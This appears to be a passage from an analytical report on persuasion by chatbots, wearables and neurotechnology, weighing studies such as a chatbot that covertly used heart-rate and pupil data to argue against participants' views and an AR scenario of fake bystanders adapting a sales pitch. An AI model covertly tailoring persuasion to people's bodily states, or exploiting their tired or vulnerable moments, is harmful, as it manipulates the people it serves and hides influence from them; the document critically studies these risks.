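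The hidden persuader thus had little opportunity to use people's familiarity and trust. The result may not apply to personal decisions, which users bring up themselves. Dana, for example, will ask about the loan even if she might never mention basic income. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that research on adapting chatbots' arguments to users has focused on political opinions, while in everyday tasks people often know too little to judge whether to trust the answer. The experiment also included no newcomers in the final conversation, so it can't show whether three months of use made people easier to persuade.

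A direct test would give people a warm or a cold model for either a month or a single conversation, assigning both at random, and then have each model make the same case on a new question. If $E$ is the persuasive effect in each group, the contribution of the relationship is

$$(E_{\text{warm, month}} - E_{\text{cold, month}}) - (E_{\text{warm, once}} - E_{\text{cold, once}})$$

A warm style may persuade people at a first meeting, so the warm model's advantage after one conversation has to be subtracted from its later advantage. If the advantage were 1 point after one conversation and 3 points after a month, the relationship would account for 2 points.

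Kirk and colleagues have already collected some of the necessary data. Every week, their participants also talked with the model about a moral dilemma, about whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, and about whether to continue with the study. Those results, which the researchers have reserved for a separate paper, could show whether people changed their minds more with a closeness-seeking model, and whether the difference grew over the weeks.

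## Devices that sense a person's state and choose the moment

A chatbot on a screen works mostly from what people type, but the earpiece in the loan example detected that Dana was tired, although she had not said so, and suggested settling the matter that evening. To do this repeatedly and get better at it, a device has to run a loop in which it senses signals from her body and surroundings, infers her state, chooses an offer and a moment, delivers the offer through an earbud, a lens or the room, and measures what she does next.

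### From a pulse to a guess about a feeling

Ambient devices can record voice, gaze, heart rate, location and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Signal quality depends partly on where the sensor sits. *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* used a Garmin wristband that measures the pulse by shining light into the skin. The researchers chose it for convenience and cost, although chest electrodes measure heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats, more accurately. Participants had to wear the band fairly tightly, charge it, and keep Bluetooth and an app running for two weeks. Most people would probably forget one of these sooner or later, and the device would then have no usable data.

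Glasses and headsets mainly add information about the surroundings. In *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) describes how Apple's Vision Pro and Meta's Quest 3 headsets map a room with cameras and depth sensors. Meta's Quest 3 and Ray-Ban smart glasses also have AI models that can process live images and sound. A lender might well learn more from seeing that Dana is in a car showroom than from her pulse.

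Inferring a feeling is harder. Heart rate variability tends to fall when people feel stressed, but according to *Assessing Minority Stress and Physiological Response Through Ecological Momentary Assessment and Sensors*, the link in daily life is often small. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of research on students, describes two tests of the stress score that Garmin calculates from this variability. In one, the score was associated with fairly intense positive moods but not with agitated negative ones, so a lender that used such a score to find worried customers might find cheerful ones instead. In the other, the score barely helped to predict how stressed people said they were, and heart rate was a better predictor.

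Some systems do better over longer periods. *Digital phenotyping for assessment and prediction of interoception, chronic stress, and self-regulation* lists a study of 140 women in which a model used sleep, activity and smoking status, as well as heart rate, to classify chronic stress from social tension with 79% accuracy. Another model used skin conductance and movement to tell whether office workers' stress had gone up or down, and was right 69% of the time.

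Even 79% accuracy would be a poor basis for choosing a moment. Suppose Dana is too tired to think clearly for a tenth of her waking day, and the earpiece is right 79% of the time both when she is that tired and when she isn't. In 100 checks, it would correctly flag about 8 of the 10 tired moments and wrongly flag about 19 of the other 90, so about seven in ten alerts would be false.

A persuader might not need to name the feeling at all. The system could simply record Dana's signals each time it makes an offer and learn which patterns come before a yes, much as a feed learns from clicks. But this takes a lot of offers. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two acceptance rates that average $\bar p$, a standard rule of thumb for the number of offers needed at each kind of moment is

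$$n \approx \frac{16\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{\delta^2}$$

If Dana accepts 10% of offers when she is alert and 15% when she is tired, the system needs about 700 offers in each state to detect the difference. She would stop wearing the earpiece long before it had offered her 1,400 loans, so the company would have to learn from thousands of other customers what tends to work on tired people, and apply that to Dana. Learning from one person's own responses is more promising for small, frequent actions, such as opening an app or going for a walk.

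### Prompts that arrive at the right moment

Health researchers have tested the later steps of the loop, because an app that could reach a smoker just before a cigarette would be very useful. They call such a system a just-in-time adaptive intervention. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* explains that designers look for moments of vulnerability or opportunity, when a person is especially likely to slip or improve, and for receptivity, the person's willingness to take in a prompt. A lender could use the same research to find when Dana is most likely to slip. But vulnerability and receptivity may conflict, since people under the most pressure may also be the least willing to read a message.

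*Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes a trial of HeartSteps, a walking app, in which 37 adults wore activity trackers for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion, and it sent nothing if the sensors showed that the person was already walking. Researchers use this design, a micro-randomised trial, to measure the effect of prompts by comparing moments with a prompt to moments without one. Suggestions to take a walk added 59 steps over the next half hour, or about half a minute of walking.

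That result appears in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, Yang, Li and colleagues' (2026) review of 37 studies. Of the micro-randomised trials they compared, four found an immediate effect on activity and three did not. Only four conventional trials reported enough data on daily steps to combine. In those trials, the timed programmes added an average of 534 steps a day, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 79 to a gain of 1,147. *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples* cites an earlier meta-analysis that found timed interventions had moderate to large effects on health behaviour, but it also calls the evidence on physical activity mixed.

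Most of these comparisons are between a whole programme and less help, so they don't isolate the value of good timing. Yang and colleagues have only thin evidence for their suspicion that timed programmes add little to a simple app. In one Dutch trial, people with the timed programme took 202 fewer steps a day than people with only a step counter, a difference that could be due to chance. But in two other trials, where the control groups also had Fitbits, the programmes added 371 and 489 steps.

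The most direct test compared adaptive reminders with reminders sent at random times and found no clear difference in how much people ran or walked, but the trial was small and could have missed a useful effect. In a study of 58 office workers, those who received messages adapted to their situation interrupted their sitting more often than those who received fixed messages (53% against 20%). However, the researchers had not assigned them to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

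A trial with smokers had problems at the sensing stage. Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025, *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*) gave people who wanted to quit a chest strap and two wrist sensors. One algorithm was supposed to detect negative feelings from breathing and heart activity, and another to detect smoking from breathing and hand movements. The phone would then send a short mindfulness exercise or an encouraging message.

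Despite extensive prior testing, the system did not detect strong negative feelings or smoking as planned. The researchers could analyse only prompts sent when people seemed fairly calm or were not smoking, not at the moments that mattered most. In the second week, participants reported fewer negative feelings after a prompt than when the app sent nothing. This suggests that the exercises helped, but it is weak evidence about the value of prompting someone at a bad moment. Participants could also delay or ignore any prompt. Of the 38 participants, the analysis covered only those who had worn the sensors regularly and completed most of the exercises.

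A device may detect a gesture more easily than a mood. In *Presenting and Evaluating a Smartwatch-Based Intervention for Smoking Relapse (StopWatch)*, 18 smokers tried a watch that recognised the hand movements of smoking and responded with a message. They generally found the messages relevant and timely, although the battery caused problems. The study did not establish whether the watch helped anyone to quit.

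People in these trials had usually volunteered for help with walking more or giving up cigarettes. A prompt to take a walk reminds them of a goal they already have, so it hardly seems to bypass their reasoning. Somebody selling a loan lacks that advantage, so their prompts might work less well. But a large company could test its prompts on millions of people, which no health researcher can afford, so the trials don't set an upper limit on what timing could achieve.

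### The hypernudge

The best-known philosophical and legal argument about such systems, Yeung's *'Hypernudge'* (2016), is older than most of the devices. Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every car, including an ambulance, and stays the same whatever drivers do. If a driver ignores a turn, Google Maps works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic. Yeung classes both as nudges because neither forces the driver to do anything, but calls Google Maps a *hypernudge* because it keeps adjusting.

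A hypernudge adjusts in three directions. It changes a person's options in response to their actions and surroundings. It sends data back to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. It also changes the options in response to trends across the whole population. The lender would need these population-wide trends because Dana will put up with so few loan offers.

Yeung argues that many nudges are designed to "by-pass" people's rational decision-making by exploiting their cognitive weaknesses. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a driver can consider a suggested route and reject it. The objection therefore depends on the account of manipulation as exploiting weaknesses. Yeung also objects that the algorithms are opaque and often trade secrets, which depends on the account of manipulation as hidden influence.

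Google Maps doesn't obviously fail either test. The driver has chosen the destination, and the new route usually responds to a real reason, such as a traffic jam. Suppose instead that a restaurant paid a navigation app to send hungry drivers past it, and the app didn't tell them. The app would adjust routes in the same way, but it would be manipulative on both accounts. Continuous adjustment makes a nudge more flexible, and perhaps more powerful, but whether the nudge is manipulative depends on its aim and means.

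Consent is the usual defence of such systems, but Yeung gives good reasons to doubt it. One study estimated that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept online. Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to be deceived. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food prominently so that customers will choose it. This would deal with much of the objection but probably weaken the nudge. An earpiece that said "I am suggesting this because you are tired" would probably weaken its suggestion in the same way.

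Yeung's main commercial examples of hypernudges are search results and Facebook's feed. If feeds are already hypernudges, the concept alone can't explain why a wristband or a pair of glasses would be worse. Devices add signals and occasions to act, but how much these matter is an empirical question.

### A thermostat for people

Rosenberg, a virtual-reality researcher, makes a more specific argument about AI systems that talk to people through glasses or earbuds. He draws on control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with systems that correct themselves. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a house, compares it with a target and switches the heater on or off. In Rosenberg's version, the AI system acts on a person instead of a house, and the target might be getting that person to buy a particular car. The system tries to influence the person, detects the reaction,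 adjusts its tactics and repeats until it succeeds.

Rosenberg imagines a man in a coffeehouse wearing AI glasses and thinking of buying a car. While he is looking elsewhere, the glasses add a virtual couple to the next table, and he overhears them praising their new car. He never speaks to them, but their conversation changes in response to his gaze, pupils and breathing. When he seems interested in the engine, they talk more about performance, and when his attention drifts during a remark about the sound system, they drop the subject.

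On both the trickery and hidden-influence accounts, this scene is wrong mostly because the couple are fake. On those accounts it would still be wrong if the couple followed a fixed script, so the example doesn't isolate what is wrong with the loop. If the man instead dealt with a virtual salesperson that he knew was artificial, sponsored and adapting to his reactions, Klenk's objection would remain. The system keeps whatever moves him towards a purchase, whether or not it gives him a reason to buy.

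To address hidden influence, Rosenberg proposes that virtual advertising should look different from real objects, perhaps by glowing, and that virtual salespeople should have to name their sponsors. Rosenberg would also ban real-time feedback loops in which AI agents try to become more persuasive, and this ban would apply even if the salesperson were open about everything.

Taken literally, such a ban could cover too much. A good teacher who notices a puzzled face and tries another explanation follows the same four steps. In a separate essay, Rosenberg (2026) exempts influence that people explicitly request, though only for medical, health and educational purposes and case by case. With this exemption, the ban would allow HeartSteps but still cover the coffeehouse couple. The exemption also implies that who set the target matters more than the loop.

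The thermostat comparison is weaker as a prediction. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but a device that detects a widening pupil has not measured an intention to buy a car. Heaters also warm houses reliably, while the walking prompts had small and inconsistent effects. Rosenberg suggests that the loop could produce the most effective form of targeted manipulation ever developed, but supports this with scenarios rather than a test of the whole system.

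### Chatbots with access to heart rate and pupil size

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment that tested part of that system. The 24 participants, aged 18 to 40 and recruited through university channels, wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. They rated 20 statements, on topics such as education and social media, from 1 to 7 and chose four on which they had a clear view. They then had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against their views in replies of at most two sentences.

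In two of the conversations, the chatbot received data on how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message, along with the person's resting averages for both. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its reply without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it had neither the data nor these instructions. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations.

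Participants did not know about the sensing during the first two conversations, and the chatbot used it in one of them. Before the third, the experimenter told them that the chatbot would have access to both signals. The chatbot used the signals in only one of the last two conversations, although participants believed it used them in both.

Wei and colleagues measured how persuasive people found the chatbot separately from how far their opinions moved.

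| Outcome | Conversations | Difference with sensing (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt persuasiveness, 1 to 7 | Before disclosure | 1.42 points higher (0.66 to 2.17) |
| Felt persuasiveness, 1 to 7 | After disclosure | 0.33 points higher (−0.11 to 0.78) |
| Movement of opinion towards the chatbot, on a 1-to-7 scale | Before and after combined | 0.57 points more (0.06 to 1.07) |
| Odds of any movement towards the chatbot | Before and after combined | 3.2 times as high (1.5 to 6.8) |

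Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's view in 25 of the 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of the 46 without it. These counts exclude three conversations because the participants started from a neutral position. In each condition, six conversations left the person more opposed to the chatbot's view.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the shift of 0.57 would be about 9.5 points, far more than the 0.43 points that personal data added in the largest political experiments. But given the margin of error, the shift could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 points. The true figure is probably lower than 9.5, as with other small studies that report a clear benefit.

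The experiment also doesn't show that the signals caused the effect. Whenever the chatbot received this data, it was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt to it, and those instructions alone might have made it more persuasive. In a preliminary test, four researchers compared replies written with and without the data and the instructions. They saw signs of emotional adaptation in 99.6% of judgements when the model had both, 15% when it had only the instructions and 3% when it had only the data. The data therefore changed what the model wrote, but the test doesn't show that the model read anyone's emotions correctly.

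A better control would give the chatbot the same instructions but another person's heartbeat data. If the chatbot persuaded people just as well, the benefit would come from having some signal to react to rather than from sensing the user.

Another possible explanation is the style of the replies. Without sensing, 92% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 68% with sensing. Someone who has just stated a firm opinion may find a plain counterargument more convincing than another question. If so, a chatbot could gain the same advantage by asking fewer questions, without measuring the person's pulse.

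Disclosure seemed to affect ratings more than opinions. After controlling for sensing, participants' ratings of felt persuasiveness fell by about 1.3 points between the second and third conversations, while their opinions moved about as much in the second half of the session as in the first. Because disclosure always came halfway through, the researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of conversation order. Still, the pattern fits the stock-picking experiment, in which what people thought of an AI was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. One participant, who by then knew about the sensing, said of the signals, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

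On the hidden-influence account, the first conversation with sensing was manipulative whether or not it worked, since participants did not know that data from their bodies was shaping the argument. It is much less clear that it bypassed their reasoning, because they heard arguments in ordinary sentences, and one participant who would not change their mind still called the chatbot's points "quite valid". To test this, researchers would have to vary the quality of the arguments and see whether sensing made people less sensitive to that quality.

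The system would probably work less well in daily life. Participants had the conversations in a plain virtual room, where the light changed little and they had 50 seconds to answer each message. Outside the experiment, sunlight changes pupil size, climbing stairs raises heart rate, and a person can take out an earbud. The experiment also measured opinions immediately after the conversations, so nobody knows whether the change lasted until the next day. However, a real device could collect months of data on the same person, a large advantage over this chatbot, which had only a few minutes.

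### Goertek and Mobvoi

ASPI's Chinese cases are one place to look for political uses of such a loop. Goertek makes smart wearables and virtual-reality devices. Zhang and colleagues report that it works on projects with China's military and security organs, and that its products with both civilian and military applications include devices for training drone pilots. Improving a pilot's skills with a training headset is different from changing the pilot's opinions without their awareness.

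The public evidence about Mobvoi, an AI company whose investors have included Google and Volkswagen, concerns generated video. *As Taiwan Voted, Beijing Used AI Avatars and Disinformation Tactics* (ASPI, The Strategist, 2024) reported that a video from Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts with links to Chinese law enforcement, appeared to come from Mobvoi's Weta365 app. The network was attacking Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party before the January 2024 election. The app's website also showed Chinese police using it to make training videos.

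ASPI infers from this that Mobvoi may cooperate more deeply with the security services. That is possible, but a police force can use a commercial video app without a special relationship with its maker. Spamouflage may also have obtained the video through an ordinary customer account. ASPI judged that the influence operations probably had little effect on the integrity of the election results, and the party's candidate won the presidency.

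USAGM's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns* describes a warning that headsets and smart glasses could collect changes in people's pupils and other subtle reactions, and that the authorities might use this data in propaganda or police interrogations. Chinese law would effectively give the state access to such data from commercial products. This makes the collection of body data a realistic concern, especially for people who can't refuse to wear a device. But in the documented cases, Goertek supplied training equipment and Mobvoi's app made videos, and neither case involved measuring someone's bodily reactions and adjusting a message to suit them.

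## Devices that read or stimulate the brain

A fast pulse or a widening pupil gives a device only indirect evidence about someone's brain. Neurotechnology records or stimulates the nervous system itself. Recording devices, such as EEG headbands, collect data that another system could use to tailor a message. Stimulating devices deliver current to the brain and can influence a person without any message. The headband that lifted Dana's mood in the loan example was a stimulator. If it had only recorded her brain activity, the lender would still have had to persuade her to take the loan.

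### What a headset records

An EEG electrode on the scalp measures voltages of a few tens of microvolts (millionths of a volt). The signal from one brain cell is too weak to register, so the electrode picks up the combined activity of huge numbers of cells working in step. The skull blurs this signal over several centimetres, but its timing is accurate to within thousandths of a second. Blinking and clenching the jaw also produce voltages, often larger than those from the brain.

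A reaction to a single picture is therefore hard to see. Averaging over $n$ showings divides the random noise by $\sqrt{n}$. If an advert causes a response of 5 microvolts and the noise is 20, then after 64 showings the noise falls to

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{64}} = 2.5$$

and the response stands out. After one showing it is a quarter the size of the noise. Software can improve on this by combining electrodes, but it still has to learn what to look for. Engineers record people in known states, then train a classifier to choose the most probable state $s$ given the signal $x$:

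$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s P(s \mid x)$$

The classifier can assign only the states on its list. If the list contains only "happy" and "sad", it will label a person who feels neither as one or the other.

EEG systems can appear very accurate at recognising emotions in the laboratory. *Current Status, Challenges, and Possible Solutions of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interface*, a 2020 review, lists one system that distinguished two emotional states with 93.5% accuracy while people looked at emotional pictures, and another that distinguished six with 83.3%. But researchers choose such pictures because they provoke clear reactions, which everyday material such as a loan offer rarely does. People can also alter their EEG by tensing a muscle or thinking about something else, so the claim in *EEG-Based BCI Emotion Recognition* that the signals are reliable because nobody can fake them seems too optimistic.

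Hospitals in China already use a quick test of this kind. In *杭州造出会“读脑术”的脑机，90秒，读懂你的情绪*, the journalist 杨 (2026) describes wearing a headband and two electrodes behind the ears, and listening with closed eyes to traffic, laughter and a crying baby. After 90 seconds the screen showed scores of 48.65 for depression and 49.70 for anxiety, both normal. The device has a medical registration for supporting diagnosis, and its maker reports more than 100,000 uses. A doctor may find the test helpful, but Dana would almost certainly notice if a lender ran it on her.

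Faster, more efficient electronics would make a hidden version more practical. Neuroscience News' *Neuromorphic Chip Decodes Brain’s Emotion Waves* (2026) reports on a chip that classifies emotions from EEG in 18 microseconds and uses 97.5% less energy than standard models. The energy saving matters for an earbud with a tiny battery, but the speed matters less because a single cycle of a ten-cycle-per-second brain rhythm lasts a tenth of a second.

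Headsets can also reveal private information about the wearer. In 2012 Ivan Martinovic and colleagues showed people digits, bank cards and maps while they wore a cheap gaming headset. The brain's response to familiar items reduced uncertainty about private details, such as a PIN digit or the person's bank, by roughly 15% to 40% compared with random guessing. This is a privacy problem, but most people would voluntarily give a budgeting chatbot some of the same information, such as the name of their bank.

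Companies are collecting such data anyway. Hunterbrook, an investigative news outlet, reports that BrainCo, a maker of EEG headbands, has apparently gathered brainwave data from schoolchildren and elite athletes. NeuroSky (2025) announced a joint venture to build "emotion-aware" products. At a Shanghai showcase in August 2026, visitors with EEG headsets switched on a popcorn machine and a fan, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Hongqiao brain-computer interface cluster unveils new innovations* (2026). Switching on a fan takes one deliberate command, which is much easier to decode than a person's opinion.

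### Implants and decoded speech

Electrodes inside the skull can pick up signals from individual cells and have produced much better results. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man with ALS, which destroys the nerves that control movement. He used a speech implant for two years without researchers present. The electrodes sit in an area that controls the speech muscles, and software decodes his attempts to talk. He helped to train the software and wants it to understand him.

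Decoding private thoughts is harder but now possible. In 2025 researchers reported that implants in four people with paralysis could decode sentences they only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy. The software also picked up some silent counting that the participants had not been asked to do. The researchers added a lock that opened when the user imagined a password, which the system recognised more than 98% of the time. Privacy with such an implant depends partly on whether its maker includes a lock.

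Brain scanners can do something similar without surgery. The National Endowment for Democracy (2025), a US-funded foundation, mentions experiments that produced rough verbal versions of a story a person imagined telling. In the best-known one, from 2023, three people each spent about 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories while software was trained on their brain responses. The software worked poorly on people whose data it had not been trained on, and participants could defeat it by silently counting or naming animals. By 2025 the same laboratory had cut the training for a new person to about an hour, so long training times offer weak protection for the future. The need for the person's cooperation protects them better, at least while the scanner fills a room.

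Police might try to use brain data on people who don't cooperate. The National Endowment for Democracy describes a proposal from a researcher at China's police university to use brainwave monitors in interrogations to detect fear or anxiety. It also says current non-surgical devices are very inaccurate. Even an accurate device would have limited value in an interrogation, because innocent people also have good reason to be afraid there.

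As of late 2026, implants remain medical devices used by small numbers of patients. In March, China's regulator approved one for people with severe paralysis, who use it to grasp objects with an air-powered glove. China Briefing's *China's Brain-Computer Interface Industry* describes the approval as the world's first of a brain–computer interface for clinical use. In the United States, the regulator has let Neuralink begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application for approval. Silverman's *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that the company has worked with more than 30 participants and that its implant is still investigational. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of device control and speech, with one on vision to follow.

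All of these applications restore abilities people had lost. They also show the trade-off a persuader would face, since the devices that read the most from the brain are used by the fewest people.

### Suishi and the Haihe Lab

ASPI's main neurotechnology case is about recording rather than stimulation. Zhang and colleagues say the company Suishi is developing an "online emotion detection and evaluation system" that would interpret and respond to emotions in real time. ("Online" in this field usually means that software processes signals as they arrive, not that it runs over the internet.) They call Suishi an important partner of Tianjin University's Haihe Lab, whose research they link to national security.

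The company appears to be Tiankai Suishi. According to its profile on the recruitment site Zhaopin, it was founded in April 2023, the Haihe Lab incubated it, and the uses of its products include rehabilitation and emotion detection. The laboratory had opened a month before the company was founded. 孔 (2026), in *脑机海河实验室打造人机共融“智慧引擎”*, identifies Gu Bin as both the company's general manager and the head of the laboratory's industry department.

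The known products of Gu's company are medical. In *Tianjin builds world-class brain-computer interface ecosystem* (Yan, 2026), Gu says that dozens of hospitals use its devices and treatments, and names screening and treatment for depression as one application. China Daily (2026) describes a stroke patient using one of the company's devices. When she imagines making a fist, the system detects this in her EEG, and electrodes on her forearm close her hand. This is a closed loop from brain to machine and back to the body, but it carries out an intention she already has.

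The security connection is plausible but less specific. Laoyaoba (2025) quotes the laboratory's leader, Ming Dong, as saying that the team's work has been used in crewed spaceflight and *tezhong zuoye*, a term that normally means hazardous or specialised jobs, not military special operations. The laboratory's researchers also fly drones using EEG caps. China Brief's *Brain-Computer Interfaces* points to China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users, which gives outsiders a reason to watch such work. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese research on brain interfaces, including the detection of emotions, was about as sophisticated as American and British work.

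Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list Suishi among the companies whose persuasive technologies are already used by Chinese propaganda, military or public-security agencies. Their article in The Strategist also gives neurotechnology that "detects, interprets and responds to human emotions" as an example of persuasive technology already serving national goals. Responding could mean alerting a doctor, playing calming music or choosing propaganda. The documented products best match the first of these, and no public evidence shows that Suishi's system has changed anyone's political views. The laboratory's executive deputy director, Ni Guangjian, told China Daily that people should keep their expectations of the technology realistic and not treat it as science fiction.

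### Neuromarketing and subliminal messages

Advertisers have used brain recordings for two decades under the name neuromarketing. A company typically records a few dozen people watching several adverts, then broadcasts the one with the most promising responses. The public sees an ordinary advert, so the recordings help the company choose its message but don't give it a new way to influence viewers.

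Measuring brain activity seems to improve predictions of what people will buy, but only modestly. In 2007 Brian Knutson and colleagues scanned 26 people who were deciding whether to buy discounted products. Brain activity predicted their choices about 60% of the time, where guessing would have been right half the time, and it improved only slightly on people's own ratings of the products. A 2015 study of 37 television adverts found that brain scans improved on questionnaires in predicting how the adverts affected sales, but EEG did not. Brain scanners cost more than the other methods and can't be worn while shopping.

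Subliminal messages attempt what neuromarketing does not, which is to influence people who have no idea that they have seen anything. The legend began in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages in a cinema. He later admitted that it had been a gimmick. A 1996 meta-analysis by Charles Trappey combined 23 results on subliminal advertising and consumer choice, and found an average correlation of about 0.06. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation in choices that the messages could account for:

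$$0.06^2 = 0.0036$$

or less than half of 1%.

Studies have found small effects from subliminal messages under favourable conditions. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a brand of iced tea too briefly for participants to notice. Those who were thirsty chose that brand more often, while the rest were unaffected. A follow-up in 2011 again found an effect among thirsty people, but only if the brand was not already their usual drink. The message seems to have influenced how people satisfied a want they already had.

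Subliminal influence usually fades fast. In laboratory tests of word recognition from 1996, it lasted about a tenth of a second. But in a 2016 study, subliminal pairs of faces and occupations affected people's guesses about income almost half an hour later. These experiments did not resemble the subliminal products that companies sold to the public. When Anthony Greenwald and colleagues tested subliminal self-help tapes on 237 people in 1991, they secretly swapped half of the labels. The tapes did not work as advertised, but more than a third of listeners believed they had improved in whatever the label promised.

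Subliminal messages are a good example of literally bypassing rational agency, but they are an ineffective way to sell a loan. A lender who wanted to influence Dana would do far better with the sponsored chatbot.

### How stimulation reaches the brain

Deep brain stimulation is the most direct method in clinical use, and most of the people who receive it have Parkinson's disease. A surgeon inserts thin electrodes into a small structure deep in the brain, and a battery under the skin of the chest sends pulses through them, typically about 130 a second. The current affects a few millimetres of tissue around each active contact. This is precise by surgical standards, but the tissue contains many cells with different functions. Clinicians then spend weeks or months adjusting the pulses to reduce symptoms.

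Transcranial magnetic stimulation needs no surgery. A coil held against the head produces a rapidly changing magnetic field, which induces current in the outer layers of the brain. Treatment for depression usually takes repeated sessions over several weeks, and the coil clicks loudly, so no one could use it on a person without their knowledge.

Wearable stimulators are closer to Dana's headband. They pass a weak current between pads on the head, and much of it flows through the scalp without reaching the brain. China Daily describes a sleep headband from a Tianjin company that combines this kind of stimulation with calming music. In a 2024 trial of 174 people with depression, those who used a stimulating headset at home for ten weeks improved by 9.4 points on a standard scale, compared with 7.1 points for those who used a sham device. A trial published in 2023 found no benefit in patients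 already taking antidepressants. Real devices therefore sometimes lift mood a little over several weeks, whereas the one in Dana's story did so while a loan offer was on the screen.

### Mood, impulse and the self

The clearest clinical case of literal bypassing dates from 1999. Doctors in Paris were testing electrodes in the brain of a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. When they switched on one contact, she began to cry within seconds and said she felt worthless and no longer wanted to live. The feeling lifted less than 90 seconds after they switched the contact off. Her despair fails the test of whether a feeling would change if the facts did, because nothing she had learned or considered caused it and no argument could have talked her out of it.

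Stimulation can also affect how people decide. In 2007 Michael Frank and colleagues gave patients with Parkinson's disease choices between options of similar value. Most people slow down for such choices, but the patients answered faster when their stimulators were on. The stimulation apparently shortened their deliberation without directing them to a particular option.

Outside the laboratory, the reported changes are more troubling. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) reports that some Parkinson's patients have developed hypersexuality after treatment and others apathy. In a Dutch case from 2004, stimulation freed a 62-year-old man from severe disability but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. With the device switched off, he was lucid but bedridden. His doctors asked him in that state whether to resume stimulation,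 and he chose to have the device switched back on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

Accounts of autonomy disagree about this case. If autonomy means acting on desires one endorses, the man arguably kept some of it, because he accepted the manic state while thinking clearly. He gave up much of it if autonomy means responding to reasons, since while manic he kept spending regardless of his bank balance.

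Researchers disagree about how often stimulation changes people. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argue that ethicists built a large debate on very little evidence. In *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) take the criticism seriously but reply that the trials Gilbert's group calls for may not show whether stimulation directly causes such changes. The literature supports the complaint about evidence. Of the 77 works covered by *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, 65 were reviews, commentaries or other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies and only two reported original quantitative data.

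Researchers also face three practical difficulties. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) points out that there are few randomised trials. Researchers don't agree on what personality is, according to the 2025 review *Deep Brain Stimulation*. And patients usually cut their medication after the operation. The drugs can cause compulsive gambling and hypersexuality, and reducing them suddenly can cause apathy, so a change after surgery may have little to do with the stimulation.

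Patients' own accounts vary. In a French study from 2006, 19 of 29 people told interviewers that they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. By contrast, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* reports that stimulation did not significantly alter patients' values, judging by the activities they preferred. *Losing Meaning* describes some patients who deny changes that their families see, and others who feel restored to a former, more energetic self. *Becoming more oneself?* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2017) explores this sense of restoration in people treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Someone who has washed their hands for hours every day against their own wishes may well govern themselves better with stimulation.

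Some patients gain measurable control over their behaviour. In a randomised trial of 251 people with Parkinson's disease, impulsive and compulsive behaviour declined over two years in those who received stimulation but not in those who received only medication. Patients knew which treatment they were receiving. The stimulation group's lower doses of medication probably explain much of the difference.

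Newer stimulators read brain signals and adjust their output in response. US regulators approved one for Parkinson's disease in 2025. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the researchers interviewed raised effects on personality and identity, including mania in patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. One researcher worried about manipulation "either inadvertently or maliciously". Stimulators and brain-computer interfaces are also merging. Alexander, in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, quotes the head of the German company Cortec, who believes its implant is the first to both treat a patient with stimulation and let the patient control a computer.

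### From a changed mood to a chosen belief

A brain stimulator can cause despair in seconds, but it cannot implant support for a political party. Stimulating one small structure can shift mood in many people because its role is broadly similar in all of them. A belief about a party depends on memories, concepts and other beliefs, which each person's brain stores in its own pattern across many regions. A stimulator with a handful of contacts and settings cannot produce such a pattern, and nobody knows what pattern it would need to produce.

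Brain stimulation has changed people's tastes, but not in ways their doctors chose. In 2014 doctors in Amsterdam described a man who developed a passion for Johnny Cash's songs after receiving brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the stimulator's battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. His doctors had not intended the change and would not have known how to make him like a particular singer.

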